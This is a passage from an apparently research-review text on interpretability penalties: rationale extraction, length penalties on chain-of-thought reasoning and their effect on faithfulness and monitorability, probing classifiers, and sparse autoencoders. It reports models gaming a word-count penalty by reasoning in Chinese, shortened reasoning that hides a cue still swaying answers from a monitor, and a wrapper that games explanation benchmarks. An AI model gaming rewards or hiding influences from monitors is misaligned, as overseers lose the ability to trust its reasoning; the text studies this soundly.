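where |z| is the number of picked words, L is the length of the text and d is the share of the text that the generator may pick for free. If d is 0.2, a generator can pick 20 words from a 100-word text at no cost.

They used this penalty to test Lei and colleagues' design fairly, and compared it with their own method, FRESH, which avoids joint training. FRESH first trains a classifier on full texts and scores each word by its importance to that classifier. It keeps a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, and trains a separate predictor on these extracts alone. With 10% of the text, FRESH scored 0.68 on a task about medical trials, compared with 0.73 for a model given the full text and 0.53 for the jointly trained design. On film reviews, with 30% of the text, the three scores were 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87.

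FRESH removes the reward for collusion, because the new predictor's success does not affect which words are chosen. Some hidden signals may remain, because the first classifier has read the whole text and a predictor trained on its selections could still learn that certain positions go with certain labels. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to a related test that retrains a model on selected features.

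Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, take a different route. The information bottleneck is a principle for compressing an input so that it keeps what is useful for predicting the label and little else. Their generator assigns each sentence a probability p of being picked, and the researchers set a target π, such as 0.1. The penalty for each sentence is

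β [p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))]

which is zero when p equals π and grows as p moves away in either direction. The generator therefore gains nothing by pushing its extracts below the target length.

Paranjape and colleagues compared this penalty with three alternatives on six tasks. All four versions picked the same share of sentences when tested, so any differences came from training. The table shows how much the extracts overlapped with human rationales, on the same scale from 0 to 100.

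| Penalty in training | Fact checking | Multi-sentence questions | Film reviews | Yes/no questions | Medical trials | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 48.2 |
| Every sentence | 40.9 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 28.6 |
| Only above a set length | 41.6 | 21.7 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 49.3 |
| Information bottleneck | 42.7 | 24.9 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 53.1 |

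The plain length penalty did worse than no penalty on four of the six tasks, and much worse on beer reviews. The information bottleneck did best on all six. Pressure for short extracts can evidently help, but the effect depends heavily on the form of the penalty. These scores measure how well the model's choice of sentences matches people's, and a model could choose the same sentences but use them in an unexpected way. The penalty also depends only on the probabilities, so it is no higher for a sentence that serves as a code than for one that contains evidence.

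On some tasks, human rationales helped more than any change to the penalty. When Paranjape and colleagues supplied them for a quarter of the training examples, overlap on the multi-sentence questions rose from 24.9 to 54.0, and the model predicted almost as well as one that read the full text.

### What was used and how

Select-then-predict models guarantee only that the predictor never receives the words outside the extract. If the extract leaves out an applicant's gender, the predictor did not receive it directly, but the generator did, and gender may have influenced which other words the generator picked. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* points out that a model that colludes in this way in effect bases its decision on the entire document.

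The guarantee also does not cover what happens inside the predictor. Given the extract "not good", a predictor could reach the same label by combining the two words correctly, by reacting to "not" alone, or by responding to where the words stood in the text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily show why it selected a particular extract or how the predictor uses it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't fill this gap, because they too depend only on outputs. They also test a model on texts with pieces missing, which may be unlike its usual inputs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether an input is a full review, an extract or the remainder. The program passes on the classifier's normal output for full reviews, but reports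 almost no confidence in the original label for remainders. The average comprehensiveness score for one set of extracts rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and extracts for full reviews were unchanged. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, while the best method without it scored 0.38.

Jethani and colleagues proposed a check called EVAL-X to catch collusion. It scores extracts using a separate model trained on inputs with features hidden at random, so that which features are hidden carries no information about the label during training. This should catch a code based only on position. But Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways to encode the label that still get the best possible scores from EVAL-X.

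## Length penalties on written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far feeds into the next token. It can therefore use the text to store intermediate results, so the text, unlike an extract from the input, can be part of how the model works. People also read the text as an explanation, and some developers monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. But long texts are slow and expensive to produce, so developers train models to write less.

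### How length enters the reward

Reasoning models are trained largely with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. On a maths problem, the score (or reward) is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer gets the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000.

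The simplest remedy is a flat charge for every token:

reward = correctness − λ × length

Rewarding correctness minus λ × length is equivalent to minimizing "error + λ × length". *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that if λ is large, the model may start giving very short, wrong answers. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and λ = 0.001. A correct answer of 1,200 tokens then scores −0.2, lower than a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which scores −0.1.

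Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid this by charging only correct answers and limiting the charge. A correct answer earns

1 − α σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are for the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and α is less than 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length scores 0.8, and one a standard deviation longer scores 0.71. Wrong answers score 0, so a correct answer of any length scores higher.

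Length budgets can also vary with difficulty. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, found that a single limit lowers accuracy most on hard problems. When they cut off a small model's attempts at 4,096 tokens during training, its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.7% on a standard set of maths problems and from 28.9% to 19.2% on a harder competition. They instead sort problems into easy, medium and hard by how often the model solves them. Each group has its own target length, and a correct answer within the target earns a bonus. With this method, accuracy on the competition rose by 6.1 points and token use fell by 63%.

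*HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) compares the length of each attempt with the model's shortest correct answer so far to the same problem. If the first correct answer takes 500 tokens, it earns 1, with no adjustment for length. A later correct answer of 167 tokens earns an extra 0.87 and sets the new record. Another correct 500-token answer would then earn only 0.3. Training with this reward made one small model's answers 49% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. Training the same model on correctness alone made its answers 26% shorter, so the length reward accounted for only part of the change.

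Commercial developers use such rewards too. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes adding one to a model's training. All these rewards depend only on the answer and the length, not on whether the text shows how the model reached the answer.

### Missing steps or missing padding

A model does a lot of computation for each token, so it can carry out a step without writing it down. For example, a model that approves loans could check the extra conditions for self-employed applicants without mentioning them, and a length penalty would reward the omission. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) presents shorter reasoning as a sign of "capability internalization". Internalising steps is good for efficiency, but readers can no longer see those steps.

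On the other hand, much of the text may be padding. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, to predict each model's final answer while it was still writing. On fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the beginning, long before another language model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the text went on. Stopping the model once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

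On easy questions, then, a length penalty could remove a lot of text without removing any step that led to the answer. It might also make the text more faithful, since the long version reads like deliberation even though the answer was already fixed.

Length alone is weak evidence of which of these has happened. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest reasoning of the models tested, with a median of 951 tokens, and the second-highest faithfulness, at 84.9%. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and scored 56.9%. But these models differ in many other ways, so a better test is to shorten a single model's reasoning and see what changes.

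### Three penalties on three models

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a study from October 2026, did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on about 2,200 competition maths problems, using three methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens and scores what is left. It puts no pressure on answers that already fit.
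- L1, which has nothing to do with the L1 measure of sparsity, comes from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*. It states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- The group length penalty (GLP) compares attempts at the same problem. A correct answer gains if it is among the shorter attempts and loses if it is among the longer ones.

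They measured faithfulness by simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do. The observers were three other language models. Each saw a question, the tested model's answer and a similar question, and predicted the answer to the similar question, once without the reasoning for the original answer and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

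NSG = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Qwen3-8B, the observers were right 68.3% of the time without the reasoning and 77.8% with it. The reasoning removed 9.5 of the 31.7 points of error, so NSG was about 30%. NSG comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which judges explanations by prediction rather than by matching steps. That paper found scores of 11% to 37% across 18 models.

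The questions came from seven datasets. In six, the task is to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and in the seventh it is to choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The similar questions were real entries that came from the same dataset and differed in a few details. The table shows NSG as a percentage.

| Model | Before training | ThinkPrune | GLP | L1, 512 tokens | L1, 1,000 tokens | L1, 3,000 tokens |
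|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 29.6 | 33.1 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 26.4 |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. The exceptions are evidence against the idea that shortening itself causes the drop. GLP made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 65% shorter and raised its score. ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 42% and Olmo3-7B by 29% with no loss. With L1, Qwen3-8B did better at the tightest target than at the loosest.

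### Less predictable answers

Most of the losses came from changes in the models' answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each model each question ten times and found that the trained models usually answered less consistently. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, no explanation can help an observer predict its answer more than 60% of the time. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and more weakly with changes in length (0.46).

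On the diabetes questions, the original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of attempts for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but the answers no longer closely matched the glucose level, and NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

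A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the text leaves more out. *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that NSG was meant for comparing explanations of fixed behaviour, and that it shifts when training makes a model more or less predictable. It is also unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from the pressure on length, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with the original, not with a copy trained on the same problems without a length reward.

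L1 seems to have damaged Olmo3-7B generally. The model's accuracy on a standard maths test fell from 92% to about 70%, and it wrote almost as much with a target of 512 tokens as with 3,000. But general damage can't explain every loss of faithfulness, because GLP lowered Qwen3-4B's faithfulness by almost 10 points while leaving its maths accuracy intact.

Some evidence also suggests that the text itself became less informative. For Qwen3-4B with the two tighter L1 targets, inconsistency explained only about a quarter of the loss. The text was also least helpful when a small change to the question changed the model's answer. Such changes are especially important because they show what a decision depended on. For these questions, reading the original models' reasoning made the observers 2 to 3 points less accurate, and after training the effect worsened by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the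 15 cases.

In one example, the original Olmo3-7B gave a shallow explanation before it had been trained to be brief. It was given two patients who differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes, and it answered "no" for the low-risk patient and "yes" for the medium-risk one. Its reasoning about the first patient dismissed genetic risk and based the answer on glucose, so all three observers who read it wrongly predicted that the model would answer "no" for the second. Without the reasoning, all three predicted correctly.

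### Detecting what changed an answer

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning alone that something in the prompt changed the answer. They added a cue to each prompt, checked how it affected the model's answers, and asked another language model whether the reasoning showed the cue's influence. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many influenced answers the monitor catches with how well it avoids false alarms. A monitor that flags every answer or none scores 0.

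In one test, the cue was information about the user's opinions, which might lead a model to say what the user wants to hear. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. In the other test, the cue was a sentence in a medical question, such as one saying that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token L1 target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score, for instance, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

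The medical test gives the study's best evidence that a short text can omit something the model still uses. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that matched the cue, the share whose reasoning ignored it, as judged by the monitor, rose from 6% to 40% at the 512-token target. Yet the cue influenced the answers at least as much as before. Saying that colleagues favour an option takes only a sentence, so the need to save space can't fully explain why the cue disappeared from the reasoning.

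Losses were larger when training had cut a greater proportion of a model's reasoning, and absolute length mattered less. Olmo3-7B at the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. This suggests that mild pressure may mostly remove padding while stronger pressure starts to remove relevant steps, although the study did not classify the missing text as one or the other. It also used small models and short tasks, so the results may not apply to models that work on long tasks with tools.

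### Why earlier results disagree

According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, two earlier studies reached different conclusions about how length penalties affect monitorability. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on reasoning longer than a fixed threshold.

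The two penalties may have put very different pressure on the content of the reasoning. MacDermott and colleagues' models learned to game the word count by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple count comes out very low. A model that can lower its penalty this way has less need to leave anything out. A length threshold can force omissions if it is too low to fit the relevant steps.

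The tasks could matter too. Reasoning on a toy task may contain little padding, so a penalty starts to remove relevant steps sooner. On ordinary questions, a model can often save many tokens by dropping repetition and needless checks. Each study tested only one penalty, so the results can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the task.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that tighter limits improved monitorability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with responses capped at 4,096, 6,144 or 8,192 tokens. Average monitorability was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29 respectively. They suggest that a looser cap encourages rambling text that is harder to monitor. Their tightest cap was still eight times the L1 target that caused the large losses on medical questions, so the two findings are compatible.

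However, higher monitorability may not mean that the answer depends more on the written reasoning. Across their training runs, Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability tended to rise when the model drew more information from the prompt, and often fell when the answer drew more from the reasoning. Reasoning that stays close to the prompt is more likely to mention a cue, whether or not the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

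## Simple probes for what a network represents

Written reasoning can omit things that a model uses, so researchers also look for them in the model's activations. They often use a probe, a small classifier like the one in the previous section that predicted a model's final answer while the model was still writing. Belinkov (2021) describes the procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records its activations at one layer, and trains a probe to predict a property of the input from those activations, such as whether a word is a noun. The network does not change. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the property is decodable from that layer.

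It is hard to decide how powerful a probe should be. A large probe with enough data can learn the task itself, so it could learn English grammar from the activations for sentences even if the network had learned none. A small probe can't do this, but it may miss information that the network stores in a more complex form. Many researchers use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. This restriction is a simplicity penalty that sets a fixed limit on the probe's complexity.

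A simple probe may find a property, or something correlated with it, that the network never uses. It may also miss a property that the network does store.

### Three out of four

XOR is the smallest example of a property that a linear probe misses. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the probe answers "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. To get XOR right, it has to meet four conditions:

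| a | b | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | c ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + c > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + c > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These can't both hold, so every linear probe gets at least one combination wrong. The probe a + b − 0.5 gets three of the four combinations right and fails when both activations are 1.

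*Logical Activation Functions* (2021) traces this limitation to Minsky and Papert's 1969 work and notes that one hidden layer removes it. For instance, a two-layer probe can compute max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1), which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows.

A linear probe would also succeed if the network had a third activation that was 1 only when a and b were both 1, because the probe could add a and b and subtract twice the third activation. Whether a linear probe can detect a property therefore depends on what the network has already computed.

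### Black and white, or mine and yours

Something very like XOR appeared in a network trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network, which suggested that the network had learned little about the board.

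With a two-layer probe, the error fell to 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error of about 25% on the untrained network, so the low error wasn't due to the probe alone. Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the information was represented linearly after all. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right on up to 99.6% of squares. Color is then an XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. To check that the network used these directions, the researchers flipped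 discs by adding the directions to its activations. Judged against the board with the flipped discs, the predicted moves had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged.

A linear probe for color therefore almost failed to detect the board. The two-layer probe was accurate but did not reveal the scheme the network was using, which researchers found by looking for a linear representation. This account is still incomplete, because late in the game the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has simpler circuits for the endgame.

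### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can do without the network's help. Their probes labeled words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Knowledge of grammar is no help with this. The probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They define

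selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe's extra 0.1 points are almost no evidence about ELMo, since a probe that size could memorize nearly any set of tags. Cutting the probe to 10 units lowered its accuracy only slightly and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

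The large probe also often mislabeled singular names that end in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them itself, a step that a linear probe is less able to perform.

The simplest probes were the most selective on both tasks that Hewitt and Liang tried, but they weren't always the most accurate. In the task of finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, the most accurate probe had two hidden layers, even after tuning for selectivity. It scored 92.8%, against 91.0% for a bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe couldn't extract some information about sentence structure.

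High selectivity is evidence that a probe read something from the activations beyond each word's identity, but not that ELMo uses that information. Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to build such a control for properties of whole sentences. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used the selectivity check on two-layer probes, whose accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the colors of objects were decodable in all six models tested.

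### Counting the bits to send the labels

Selectivity leaves researchers to try out probe sizes by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accuracy and effort together in bits, in the spirit of the two-part code. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them in blocks. For the first block of t₁ labels, each with K possible values, she has no trained probe and needs t₁ log₂ K bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They repeat this until Bob has everything. The total is called the online code:

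L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

Here pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first i blocks, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the activations and labels of the next block. Encoding a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

Suppose eight words, each a noun or a verb, are split into blocks of two, two and four. If the activations separate nouns from verbs clearly, the probe might give the right label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third. If the separation is faint, those probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.8.

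| | First block | Second block | Third block | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Faint pattern | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.29 | 5.29 |

Both probes might reach the same accuracy with enough further training, but the code is shorter for the clear pattern because its probe needed fewer examples to find it.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test with a two-hidden-layer probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was misleadingly higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, while the real ones took 173. They tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags took fewer bits to send in all ten.

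They also tried a code that directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and prunes units that take more bits to encode than they save. On the next layer up, the pruned probe kept 55 and 35 units in its hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

This penalty is less strict than a ban on non-linear probes. A two-layer probe for XOR takes more bits to state than a linear one, but given enough examples, its better predictions make up for the extra bits. A short code shows that a property is easy to extract with the chosen kind of probe, but the network itself may never extract it. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which ease of extraction, measured this way, correlated with whether a model's predictions were consistent with the property. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that ease of extraction caused the model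 to use the property.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* against designing a probe for accuracy alone or simplicity alone. A researcher who pursued only accuracy would end up building the best possible grammar tool, and its success would depend more on the sentence than on the network.

If simplicity is the only criterion, the one-hot code comes out best, even though it represents each word as a single 1 in a long list of zeros and contains no knowledge of language. It does well because knowing the word is usually enough to tell its part of speech. In English, looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training data gives the right part of speech 86% of the time.

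They therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe stays on the curve, called the Pareto frontier, if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 1, 5 and 7 and accuracies of 80%, 90% and 88%. The third drops out because the second is simpler and more accurate. The area under the curve summarizes how good a representation is across all levels of complexity.

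On part-of-speech labeling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, BERT did worse at every level of probe complexity than one-hot codes and fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy. When they trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of whole English sentences, the areas were 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes, so testing a simple probe on an easy task can evidently make a rich representation look no better than one-hot codes. In Marathi, though, BERT had no advantage even on the sentence-structure task.

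The curve also depends on how one measures complexity. Pimentel and colleagues use the rank of the probe's weights, their overall size, and how well the probe can memorize shuffled labels. With any of these measures, the curve shows what probes can extract, but not what the network uses. The same is true of selectivity and code length.

### How much linear probes miss

Recent comparisons suggest that linear probes often miss little that non-linear probes would find. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared them with two kinds of non-linear probe in 72 settings, with 300 examples each. One kind never did noticeably better than the linear probe, and the other did in only four settings. With so few examples, the non-linear probes' extra flexibility mostly fitted noise.

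Reasoning models may be an exception. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would succeed. Non-linear probes usually improved little on linear ones, but for GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, the score rose from 0.64 with a linear probe to 0.76 with a non-linear one, where 0.5 is guessing. Non-linear probes did worse than linear ones on a related task, predicting the model's exact success rate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false" for models of this type, though it accepts that linear directions can approximate some of them. A failed linear probe is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the network doesn't represent the feature.

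Requiring a probe to be linear is also less restrictive than it seems. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed points from a square into small networks and used linear probes to recover each point's position. Once an untrained network with random weights had about 100 hidden units, the probes recovered the position almost perfectly, as they did from a trained network. A linear probe can succeed on any rich enough set of features, even random ones. In practice, linear probes don't always succeed on untrained networks, as the Othello example shows.

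Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the prediction backwards too, from the property to the activations. With 1,024 hidden units, position accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in activations in the untrained network and 78% in a trained one. In a network trained with a penalty on large weights, it accounted for 99%. A low score rules out the property dominating the representation, but a high score doesn't establish that it does. Neither score shows what the network does with the property.

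### Decodable but unused

Researchers train a probe after the network is finished, so the probe can succeed at decoding a property that has no effect on the network's outputs. Belinkov describes a 2021 study in which Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data where a certain property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to decode that property. He also reviews a study in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's activations. Removing a property that probes decoded accurately did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. But some probes do decode properties that the network uses. When Giulianelli and colleagues used a singular-or-plural probe to adjust a model's activations, the model got better at matching verbs to subjects.

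Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what linear probes could read and what affected the answer of a network that counts shapes in an image. They copied activations for part of one image into the network's run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the activations for a patch containing a shape, but swapping those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, swapping them could change the network's answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes read the total poorly there.

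The middle-layer result suggests that a simple probe missed information, but the evidence is weaker than in the Othello case. With three or four shapes, swapping patches often failed to restore the full count, so the patches may have held only a rough version of it. Huang and Chang used only linear probes, which can't show whether the patches held the full count in a nonlinear form.

The same gap affects probes meant to detect lies. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model followed instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing 16 features from both lists changed the answer on 13% of statements,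 compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. On held-out statements, with slightly larger sets, the difference between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The probe gave weight both to features that the model used and to features that made little difference to its answers.

Accuracy can't show which probe to choose, because probes that find different directions can be almost equally accurate. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used two methods to fit directions for types of error in medical answers. The methods classified the errors with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy, but the directions they found were clearly different.

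### A penalty that finds the right direction

When several directions fit the data about equally well, a preference for simplicity can pick out the useful one. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect A using only examples without B. "A" and "A XOR B" are the same on these examples, so the probe could learn either, but they give opposite answers when B is present. In a small network where both were linearly readable, XOR needed weights of up to about 13 and A only 4. A penalty on large weights would therefore favor A, which may explain why many probes work on new data.

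Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested the effect of such a penalty on whether a probe finds a direction that the network uses. They compared ordinary least squares, which only minimizes the probe's error, with ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights. If the activations vary independently along a set of directions, the weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

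where n is the number of examples. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 2, and ignores another with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the ignored direction dominates. With λ/n = 0.1, they become 0.49 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, for people's birth years. To test each probe's direction, they replaced one person's activation along it with another person's, then compared the decade the model predicted with the second person's real birth decade. The probe with no penalty fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. The best ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, cut the error to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the output reached 6.4, and the ridge direction was within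 about 26 degrees of it.

Testing on new data would have revealed the unpenalized probe's failure in Llama, but not in a small network that tracks the hidden state of a random process. There, the unpenalized probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, even though steering with it had almost no effect.

In both networks, the error after intervention fell and then rose again as the penalty strength λ increased, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by this error instead of by accuracy. Their mathematics explains why an unpenalized probe tends to fail, but doesn't guarantee that a penalized one will find the direction the network uses. The ridge penalty shrinks weights without limiting how many directions a probe combines, so its success is not evidence that explanations with fewer parts are more faithful.

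## Sparse autoencoders that leave holes in general features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a network's activations into features without researchers having to choose them in advance, as they must when training a probe. Training limits how many features can be active at once, which keeps the result readable. But this limit can also leave a general feature with exceptions that don't reflect how the network works.

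### Superposition and the SAE loss

The activations at one place in a network are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers. If every feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, there would be room for only 768 features. Language models seem to represent many more by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is known as superposition. The overlaps cause little confusion because only a few features are present at once.

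Superposition makes single activations hard to interpret because each one contributes to many features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activations might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE is meant to recover those directions from the sum.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f, which holds one number for each latent and consists mostly of zeros. The decoder has a direction for every latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimizes the average of

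‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S is a measure of sparsity, often L1. Some SAEs have a fixed budget instead of a λ. A TopK SAE keeps only the K most active latents for each token, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit on average, so that some tokens can use more latents than others.

### How a general feature loses a word

Suppose the activations for the word "short" are the sum of feature a, which means "starts with S", and feature b, which stands for the word itself. Their directions are at right angles and have length 1. An SAE could give each feature its own latent, or replace the latent for b with a merged latent that points along a + b. The merged latent's direction also has length 1, so its activation must be √2 to reconstruct the word's activations.

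| On the word "short" | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The merged version is just as accurate, because "short" always starts with S and so b is never needed without a. It also uses no more latents in total and has a lower penalty by either measure. But the general latent now has to stay off for "short", since the merged latent already adds a. It now means "starts with S, except for 'short'", and other common words can add further exceptions.

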